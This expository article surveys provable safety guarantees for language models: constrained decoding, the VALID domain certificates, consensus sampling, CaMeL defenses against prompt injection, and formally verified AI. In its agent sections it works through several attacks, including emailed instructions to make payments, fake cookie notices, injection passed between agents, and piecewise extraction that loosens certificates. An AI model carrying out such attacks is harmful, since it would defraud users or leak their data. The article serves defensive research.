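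Wolf and colleagues' theorem can also fail to apply because the context is too short, and they suggest that limits on prompt length might serve as guardrails. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires a prompt of more than three sentences whenever α is below about one in 8,000. But the length it gives is sufficient for bad behavior, not necessary, so a three-sentence limit would not prove that the model is safe. If the limit were 1,000 sentences, α would have to be below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for the theorem not to apply.

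Rice's theorem rules out a single method that judges every program, but engineers don't have to accept every program. They can write software in a form that a checker can handle and reject whatever the checker can't prove. For example, a program whose last step clamps its output to a fixed range will stay within that range however complicated the earlier steps are. Similarly, a language system that can only choose among 200 approved answers will always give an approved answer, although it may choose the wrong one. Researchers disagree about how far this approach can extend to advanced AI.

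The theorems also allow guarantees about particular outputs. Emde and colleagues limit the probability of specific off-topic answers for every possible prompt. Their limit is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' result because it depends on the answer, not the prompt, so even a prompt that completely changes the underlying model's behavior can't raise it.

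## Bounding what a language model says for every prompt

Engineers can restrict a chat assistant's answers through the program that picks each token, even though they can't confine the prompts people send to a known range. If the restriction doesn't depend on the prompt, it holds for every prompt, including those an attacker has yet to write.

### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Engineers can enforce the format with grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar is a set of rules that determines which texts are valid, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to apply one while the model writes. Before each token, a parser (a program that checks text against the grammar) finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid text. *Efficient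 Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines them as

{v : xvy is valid for some text y},

where x is the answer so far and v is the next token. The decoding program sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

Suppose the grammar accepts only the label "tablets per day" followed by a whole number from 0 to 99. Then no prompt can make the model output a threat or a recipe for poison, but the model can still output 10 when the correct number is 2.

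A finished answer is always valid, but the model may not finish. If the grammar allows nested brackets, the model can keep opening new ones until it reaches its token limit, and the parser will accept every step. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance an upper bound on how many tokens a partial answer still needs. Its decoder uses these bounds to drop partial answers that may not finish within the limit, and everything it outputs is valid.

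Masking tokens can also change the answer itself. Suppose someone asks whether a dose is safe, and the grammar accepts only "Safe" or "Unsafe". Without the grammar, the model would begin with "Safe" 60% of the time, but only 5% of those answers would end there. Usually it would add a condition, such as "Safe only if a doctor prescribed it". It would begin with "Unsafe" 40% of the time, and 75% of those answers would end there. Among its one-word answers, 91% would be "Unsafe". With the grammar, it answers "Safe" 60% of the time, because the program blocks the condition only after the model has written "Safe". *GrammarRL* (2026) traces the problem to the parser, which checks whether a valid ending exists but not how likely the model is to write it. The paper's remedy is to train the model with the grammar in place and reward complete answers.

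Some methods check the meaning of the output as well as its form. For computer code, *ChopChop* (2025) checks whether any program that completes the text so far could meet a specification of what the program should do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce every finite text. It shows that a filter that blocks all forbidden texts and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. So does a ban on false statements about adding whole numbers, but a ban on false statements about adding and multiplying them does not. When no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

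Amer and colleagues caution that these errors may still be rare. For any pattern of use, a long enough list of approved texts covers all but a tiny share of the permitted answers. Like Rice's theorem, the result doesn't strictly apply to real models, because their answers have a maximum length.

### A certificate for each forbidden answer

No grammar describes all sensible health advice, so a company that wants its health chatbot to stay on topic needs another method. Emde and colleagues developed one called domain certification. They divide all possible texts into those in the service's domain, a forbidden set F that the operator wants to prevent, and a harmless remainder. To decide whether a text outside the domain belongs in F, they ask whether an attacker would want it and whether it could harm anyone. Instructions for tax fraud belong in F, while endless repetitions of "The sky is blue"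 do not. A love poem might belong in F, because people could use the chatbot to write poetry at the company's expense.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the system answers prompt x with exactly the text y. The researchers define two kinds of certificate:

- An atomic certificate for a text y guarantees that M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.
- A domain certificate guarantees that M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in F.

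Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable main model L with a guide G, a small language model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It works as follows:

1. Draw an answer y from the main model and count its tokens, N.
2. Calculate L(y|x), the probability of this answer under the main model, and G(y), its probability under the guide, which receives the answer without the prompt.
3. Return the answer if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where the engineer has chosen k, an allowance in bits per token.
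4. Otherwise draw another answer. After T failed attempts, decline to answer.

The proof takes only a few lines. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never returns it, so M(y|x) = 0. If y passes, rearranging the test gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y). The system returns y on any one attempt with probability at most L(y|x), and it makes at most T attempts. In both cases, therefore,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(y).

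The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, because the guide never receives it. An attacker can raise L(y|x) as much as they like without affecting G(y), so the bound holds for every prompt.

The system rejects a forbidden text when the prompt makes the main model too likely to write it. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". Suppose its bound is one in a million, with a single attempt. If the prompt tells the model to repeat the sentence, its probability is close to 1, and the system rejects it every time. If the prompt asks which animals drink milk, the main model might write the sentence once in two million answers. It then passes the test, but users see it only that rarely. An attacker does best with a prompt that puts the probability right at the limit.

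The allowance grows with the length of the answer because the log ratio between the two models' probabilities does too. Suppose the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 for permitted text and 0.01 for forbidden text. The log ratio then grows by 1 bit per token for permitted text and 3.3 bits for forbidden text, so an allowance of k = 2 bits per token separates them at any length. A fixed allowance of 20 bits would reject permitted answers longer than 20 tokens and accept forbidden answers of up to six tokens. But a growing allowance loosens the certificate. With k = 5.35, the bound shrinks with length only if the guide's geometric mean probability per token of forbidden text is below about 2.5%.

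### The copyright method behind it

Emde and colleagues took the idea from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), in which Vyas, Kakade and Barak tried to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. That paper's method splits the data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the two models was not trained on it. The system samples answers from a third model, which may have been trained on all the data, and accepts an answer only if its probability under the third model is at most 2^k times its probability under each of the other two.

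The copyright method samples until an answer passes, which multiplies its bound by 1/ν, where ν is the chance that a sample passes. If only one sample in a million passes for a given prompt, the bound becomes a million times looser. VALID gives up after T attempts, so this factor never exceeds T, whatever the prompt.

The other difference is that the copyright method gives the prompt to its reference models. If a user types "print the following text" and pastes in a page of a novel, even a model that never trained on the novel will print the page. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. But in a chatbot that has to stay on topic, this behavior would let users bring in any topic they like. Leaving out the prompt prevents this, but the guide then has no information about which question an answer responds to.

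### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had 2 or 8 billion parameters, and the guides had between 34 and 184 million. The forbidden test texts included film reviews and Bible passages for the Shakespeare system, and answers to non-medical questions for the medical one. When the researchers set k so that the system rejected 10% of permitted answers, at least 95% of the forbidden texts in each domain had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

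To measure the improvement over the main model, the researchers compared each certificate with the probability that the main model gave the same text after its original, harmless question. In the medical test, the certificate was lower by a median of 24 orders of magnitude. Results varied more for answers the main model generated itself. The certificate was lower by a median of 33 orders of magnitude, but for a tenth of these answers it was at least eight orders of magnitude higher than the main model's probability.

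Setting k to 5.35 best separated the forbidden medical test texts from the permitted ones, rejecting 99% of the former and 1% of the latter. These are measured detection rates, like those of any out-of-distribution score, and only the certificates hold under attack.

A domain certificate is only as strong as the weakest atomic certificate in F. Since nobody can list all of F, the researchers used their forbidden test texts as a sample. For the medical system, achieving a limit of ε = 10⁻⁵ on every text in the sample required rejecting 15% of permitted answers. The researchers also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research. They counted a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the system accepted the written reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

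The system did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. It scored 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and only 37.1% even at ε = 1, where the bound is vacuous. Many of the answers differed from the research questions and answers in the guide's training data, so the guide gave them low probabilities. The guide is itself a learned model, and its training data doesn't cover every input. These gaps can't invalidate a certificate, because the calculation uses the guide's actual output, but they can make the system reject legitimate answers.

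Short answers are another weakness because they can be ambiguous. The text "10 million people every year" could answer a question about tourism or about a disease. The researchers removed such texts from the forbidden set and focused on answers of at least ten tokens, so their figures don't apply to a chatbot that often replies in a few words.

Allowing more attempts reduces false rejections. Five attempts roughly halved them when k was above 2, while the bound became only five times looser. This works only if the main model's answers vary, since a model that repeats a rejected answer will fail the test again.

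The guide can't replace the main model. In a toy task of sorting sequences of characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60 to 67% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for the larger general model. The guide only has to recognize permitted text, which is easier than answering questions well.

### What the guide cannot judge

Emde and colleagues point out that their guide assigns a probability to an answer without taking the question into account. If someone asks a tax chatbot how often to file a return, "Once a year" is a good answer. If someone asks how often to shower, the guide gives the same words the same probability, so the system may accept them. The researchers suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, as in "You should shower once a year", which the guide can detect as off topic.

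Small guides also capture meaning poorly and may not distinguish similar sentences that contradict each other. A medical guide could therefore rate "Take ten tablets a day" about as highly as "Take two tablets a day". The domain certificate covers neither sentence, because both are medical advice. The researchers say that VALID can stop a model from responding on other topics but probably can't align it, meaning make it behave as its developers intend on permitted topics.

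This restricts the method to narrow services. A general assistant would need a guide trained on nearly every topic, including chemistry, computer security and medicine. Such a guide would give much higher probabilities to harmful text on those topics, which would loosen the certificates where they matter most.

An attacker can also try to raise the guide's probability through the answer itself. For example, the prompt could tell the main model to begin its answer with a string of characters to which the guide assigns a high probability, then give instructions for a bomb. The bound still holds, because it uses the guide's probability for the complete answer, including the string. But nobody will have calculated a certificate for that text in advance, and the certificate may be looser than any in the test set.

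### From one sentence to all of them

Suppose a forbidden sentence has 20 tokens, and the guide gives each a probability of 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256. With k = 5.35 and one attempt, its certificate is

2^(5.35 × 20) × 2^(−8 × 20) = 2^(107 − 160) = 2⁻⁵³,

or about one in nine quadrillion. But someone who wants advice on tax fraud doesn't need one exact sentence. If a writer could choose among eight suitable tokens at each position, there would be 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ ways to word the advice. Adding up their certificates gives 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁵³ = 2⁷ = 128, a vacuous bound.

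The true probability of a forbidden answer could reach 1. Suppose a prompt makes the main model choose evenly among all 2⁶⁰ forbidden sentences. Each sentence then has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ under the main model and 2⁻¹⁶⁰ under the guide, a difference of 100 bits. The test allows up to 107 bits, so the system accepts whichever sentence the model writes. Every answer to this prompt would be forbidden, although no single sentence's probability would exceed its certified bound. The certificates don't rule this out, although the main model may never behave this way and the medical system rejected 99% of the forbidden test texts at this setting.

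Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing the bounds over F, the set of forbidden texts, is intractable, so they bound only the probability of the likeliest one. However, their advice on choosing the bound ε depends on that sum. For a service that handles ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one answer from the set a year, they recommend certifying at about ε = 10⁻⁹. That is about 315 million requests a year, so each forbidden text would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. The certificates therefore guarantee the once-a-year limit, on average, for a set of three texts, but allow up to 315 forbidden answers a year for a set of 1,000.

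In the 20-token example, any one sentence would appear at most once in about 29 million years. The certificates therefore support the once-a-year reading for sets of up to 29 million sentences, but 2⁶⁰ is 40 billion times that number. The table compares other rules for the same sentences.

| Rule | Bound for one sentence | Bound for all 2⁶⁰ | Effect on permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5.35 bits per token | 2⁻⁵³ | Vacuous | 1% rejected in the medical test |
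| k = 3.58 bits per token | 2⁻⁸⁸ | 2⁻²⁸, less than one a year | More rejected |
| 20 bits for the whole answer | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | Most long answers rejected |
| A grammar that excludes the sentences | 0 | 0 | Everything outside the grammar blocked |

In this example, each extra token multiplies the number of sentences by 8 and each certificate by 2^(k−8), so the total bound shrinks with length if k is below 5 and grows if k is above 5. For real text, nobody knows how many ways there are to word a harmful answer, or what probability the guide assigns to the untested ones.

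*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines "harmful reachability" as the total probability of all harmful continuations of a prompt up to a chosen length. Two models that both refuse a request in testing can differ greatly on this measure. Wadhwa and colleagues can bound such a total for one exact prompt if a program can recognize the harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses sampling to bound it for a chosen prompt, but the result doesn't extend to the prompts an attacker may invent.

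### Limits on a whole set of answers

Vyas and colleagues had already proved a bound for sets in their copyright work. If the probability of every answer is at most 2^K times its probability under a safe model, then adding up any set of answers gives

P(set | prompt) ≤ 2^K · P_safe(set | prompt).

The safe model's total probability for the set must be small enough to remain small when multiplied by 2^K. That total already includes every sentence in the set, so the number of sentences doesn't matter separately, and nobody has to list the set or even define it.

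*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) applies a budget of this kind while the model writes. At each token, the method combines the predictions of a strong model and a safe one. The budget limits how far the result can diverge from the safe model, and within that limit the method stays as close to the strong model as possible. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like a passage the strong model has memorized, the starting budget is smaller. For every prompt, the total divergence stays below a chosen K.

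The main version from He and colleagues limits the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, a much weaker guarantee than limiting the ratio for every answer. Suppose the limit K is 100, using natural logarithms, and the safe model gives a forbidden set of answers a total probability of q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A limit on the average guarantees only that the other model gives the set a probability of at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/q), or 44%. A limit on every answer guarantees at most e¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷. They also built a version with this stronger guarantee, which gave a better tradeoff between fluency and copying than the main version but a worse one for factual accuracy.

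In their main test, they anchored Llama 3.1 70B to a safe 1.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained only on openly licensed text. They looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. With the best of these settings, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone.

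He and colleagues suggest that the method could also keep a model within a domain. But the safe model also receives the prompt, so an attack can raise its probability of giving a forbidden answer. This is a minor problem for copyright, because a model that never trained on a novel is very unlikely to recite it unless the prompt contains the text. To prevent harmful advice, the safe model would need to be safe after every prompt, which is what engineers wanted to guarantee in the first place.

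Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s out of several models are safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates the answer's probability under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it declines to answer.

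Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the system accepts it with probability 0.015/0.02 = 75%. If a compromised model produces a forbidden answer with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 10⁻⁹, the system accepts it about once in 300 million times. For every prompt and every set of answers, the probability that the system gives an answer from the set is at most R times the average probability for the s models least likely to give one. If that average is 10⁻⁹ for the set of all forbidden answers, in every possible wording, and R is 10, the limit is 10⁻⁸. At ten requests a second, this allows about three forbidden answers a year on average.

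The 10⁻⁹ is hard to establish. Some attacks work on many language models, and if one prompt works on every model, the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in several models.

The system can also decline to answer often. If Z is the average chance that a sampled answer passes, the system declines with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 10, this is 11% for Z = 0.2 but 99% for Z = 0.001. Z may be small even when the language models are harmless, because they may rarely agree on the exact wording of an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never declines and still has a proven limit on risk. But if every model in the group would give only forbidden answers to some prompt, a system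 that has to choose one of those answers will give a forbidden one.

These guarantees apply to each prompt separately, but a user can send thousands of prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright condition and still let users copy works verbatim, and notes that the condition guarantees nothing across many prompts. VALID's certificates also weaken when an attacker asks for a text in pieces. In the earlier example, the certificate limits the probability of the whole 20-token sentence to one in nine quadrillion, but it limits the probability of a five-token piece to 2^(5 × (5.35 − 8)), or about one in 9,700. If an attacker can recognize a correct piece, the certificates don't rule out collecting all four pieces in about 39,000 requests.

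## Limiting what a language model can do, whatever it reads

Many language models now work as agents, meaning they can call tools, such as functions that send an email or move money. A tool call is only text until another program carries it out. Engineers can therefore prove that this program never carries out certain requests, whatever text the model produces. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training data or the prompt. The monitor in the Simplex architecture protects a physical system in the same way.

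The main threat to agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the text of the email as a single stream of tokens. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore instructions in another.

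### An assistant that can send money

Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and can request bank payments. Under a permission rule, the payment program pays only recipients on a list, and at most $300 a day in total. Only the user can change the list or the limit, on a screen that the assistant can't operate.

A short proof shows that the limit holds. Let S be the total paid today, which starts at 0. Before paying an amount a, the program checks that a is positive and that S + a ≤ 300. It then adds a to S. No payment can raise S above 300, so the limit holds whatever the assistant has read. The proof assumes that the program handles one request at a time. If S is 200 and two requests for $100 arrive together, both could pass the check before the program updates S, and the total would reach $400.

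Trying thousands of times doesn't help an attacker exceed the limit, whereas the certificates for forbidden texts allow more failures as requests accumulate. The limit renews every day, so it permits payments of up to $109,500 a year to recipients on the list unless an engineer adds a yearly limit.

An information-flow rule restricts where data may come from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give one for payments:

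AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point of every possible run". A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source, such as an email, or depends on a value that does. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an email.

| Event | List and daily limit | No emailed data in recipient or amount |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes the model request a payment to a stranger | Blocked | Blocked |
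| An email makes the model pay the landlord $250 a second time | Allowed | Blocked |
| The user asks the assistant to pay the amount on an emailed bill | Allowed within the limit | Blocked |
| The model misreads the user's request for $25 as $250 | Allowed within the limit | Allowed |
| The model recommends a fraudulent investment | Not covered | Not covered |

The second rule stops more attacks, but it also stops an ordinary task. Neither rule covers advice. The model could tell the user that the landlord has a new account number. If the user adds that number to the list, the permission rule will allow the next payment to it. A filter for bad advice would have the same limits as other methods that judge text by its meaning.

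### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to enforce information-flow rules, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the user writes, "Pay the electricity bill that arrived today." CaMeL then works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the bill, extract the amount and pay it to the electricity company.
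2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The program passes the email to a second model, which has no tools. This quarantined model must return an answer of a fixed type, in this case a number.
4. The interpreter stores the number without showing it to the planning model. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the number came from and who may read it. Any value calculated from the number inherits its tags.
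5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the arguments and their tags. The system then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

If the email contains an instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it completely, but it can only return a number. The program already specifies the recipient, and nothing in the email can add a second payment. The attacker can change the amount to $5,000, but the amount's tag shows that it came from an email, so the policy can stop the payment.

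In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) use "control-flow integrity" for the guarantee that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches runs, but can't add new ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the quarantined model behaves, so it holds even when that model reads emails unlike anything in its training data.

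A fixed plan is not enough without the tags. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own, and the plan then sends them the document. Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the system into two models had this weakness. CaMeL's policy can block sending the document to an untrusted address.

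CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest, and someone has to write and maintain its policies. Information can also leak without passing through a tool's arguments. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Willison also worries that people who receive too many approval requests may start to agree without reading them.

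### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging, with attacks hidden in the data. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that GPT-4o completed 83.0% of harmless tasks without protection, while CaMeL's published figure for the same model was 53.6%. Attacks succeeded in 57.7% of cases without protection and in none with CaMeL. CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

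Other results vary widely. Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate under a strict policy. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. These tests used different setups, so the figures don't show a trend.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Tasks are harder under CaMeL partly because the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to add descriptions of the format of each tool's results.

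A less restrictive defense can score better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. The agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks, and no attack succeeded. But the researchers tested only known attacks, and they argue that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's guarantee also covers untried attacks, as long as they work by adding steps to the plan.

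The restriction hinders agents more when they operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the right click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model plan in advance for many possible screens. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without the restriction.

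These agents were also vulnerable to attacks that stay within the plan. For example, an advertiser can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The quarantined model reports a cookie notice, the agent follows the plan's branch for cookie notices and clicks on it, and the browser opens a malicious site. Policies help less here than with payments, because the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do.

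### When agents work together or keep secrets

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent coordinated two others. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The first helper agent read the applications from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to the second helper. The second helper's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to the outsider to its plan.

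Their remedy splits every request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of data, which it can't see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the new protocol. *SPA* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that store data between requests, by keeping security labels attached to that data.

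A rule against disclosing any private data would stop some agents from doing their job. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to reveal when the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if prompt injection lets an attacker learn no more than they could from the reference agent. This definition allows an injection to reveal when the user is free, since a genuine meeting request would reveal that too, but not a password reset code.

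Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if the system permanently revokes every tool an injected instruction could make the agent call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent instead reads an email and then an account number before losing the ability to send messages, an instruction injected in the email can make it send the number first.

A proof assistant has checked the theorem, but the theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers at most one tool call and that the model obeys these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding whether to obey. It also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem covers only leaks, and a payment to a thief need not reveal any secret, so the assistant in the earlier example would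 still need its permission rule.

### Checking proofs before the agent acts

CaMeL applies its policies when the program reaches a tool call, possibly after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the plan before any tool runs. They convert it into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that explores every possible path through those states. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and rewrites the plan. Checking the plan this way also allows rules about whole runs, such as a requirement that the agent eventually resolve or escalate every security incident it opens. The checker fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. Others depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

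Permissions can also pass from one request to the next. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a design in which every request carries a digital signature and a list of permissions. When an agent derives a new request from an earlier one, the new request may use only the resources that both requests' permissions allow. If the original request prohibits payments, no later request derived from it can make one. The design does not block a harmful request that stays within its permissions.

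*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches conditions to each proposed action and checks them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In a test on a protected file system, this blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe ones. The other unsafe actions got past the Lean checks because the conditions didn't cover them. The certificates provide what Koomullil calls computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated condition, but not semantic verification, which would show that it is correct in the real world.

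*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three successive checks for agents that act physically, such as a care robot that visits patients' rooms. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the instructions and policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The second checks whether current conditions lie within the operational design domain, and blocks entry to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movements. Under its contract, each layer guarantees some property with at least a stated probability if its assumption holds, and that property is the next layer's assumption.

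If each layer succeeds 99% of the time when the previous one has, all three succeed with probability 0.99³, or about 97%, which means about 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. If unfamiliar lighting reduced the second layer's figure to 90%, the total would fall to 88%, but a calculation using the original figures would still give 97%. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the guarantees valid as conditions drift from those used for certification is an open problem. Estimating the probabilities is another, because successive events in a robot's day aren't independent. Their contracts therefore rely on conditions staying familiar, as test accuracy does.

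### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its use of software. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

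Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. At the top of the ranking, no world model is needed, because the specification holds in every possible world. The $300 limit comes close, because it holds whatever the emails contain, although it assumes that the bank's computers work. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, it would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

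*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that an AI system write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would not try to prove anything about the neural network itself, because they consider its workings too messy. A small, trusted checker would verify the proof, and one such checker has 300 lines of code. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the program, because it can't make a correct checker accept a false proof. Secure hardware could extend this to physical actions. For example, a machine that makes DNA would only fill orders that came with a proof of safety.

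They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. This is right in principle for a computer with finitely many states, but a proof may be too long for anyone to find, and no one has a complete description of the world outside the computer.

Critics focus on that outside world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates both proposals, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof based on current physics would remain relevant after physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories seem completely accurate for the conditions in which today's AI systems operate.

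Andrew Dickson makes a stronger objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and that strong guarantees about physical events would need models and measurements that nobody has. In the case of the DNA machine, proving that a new molecule can't harm anyone would require an accurate model of human bodies in all their variety. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone.

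They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The formula shows how accurate the model must be, but ε has to come from data or expert judgment, and both are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

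A model can also list everything people might do, and the proof then has to hold for every item. This approach is sound if the list is complete, but a longer list leaves fewer actions that the verifier can approve. For example, if the user might respond to any financial advice by investing all their savings, hardly any advice can be proved harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan in advance. Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write such models,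 but it doesn't make the resulting guarantees strong.

Another objection is that proving every action safe may make an agent slower and less useful than its competitors, so companies might not adopt it voluntarily. Tegmark and Omohundro would require manufacturers of powerful hardware to block programs without proofs, which would need a worldwide standard.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: finding an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They considered the last two the hardest and wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI systems in 2026 can write long, computer-checked proofs, so the proof step has become much easier.

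The most immediate benefit is for the ordinary software around a language model. Dongol's theorem assumes that a trusted interpreter runs the plan correctly, and CaMeL's guarantee also depends on its interpreter. In 2025, Tallam and Miller recommended building a formal model of CaMeL's interpreter and proving that secrets can't leak through it. Engineers could do the same for the payment program, including when two requests arrive together. The seL4 operating system kernel, an earlier example of fully verified software, took enormous human effort.

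Even when proofs are easy to produce, they don't show whether the specification is right. Suppose an engineer writes "no payment exceeds $300" but means to limit the daily total. An AI can quickly prove that the system obeys the written rule, and the checker will accept the proof, but an attacker can still empty the account with many payments of $300. Similarly, a proof that nobody can log in without a valid password doesn't rule out a criminal persuading the user to reveal it. More proofs would not have stopped the unsafe actions that got past Koomullil's checks, because the written conditions permitted them.

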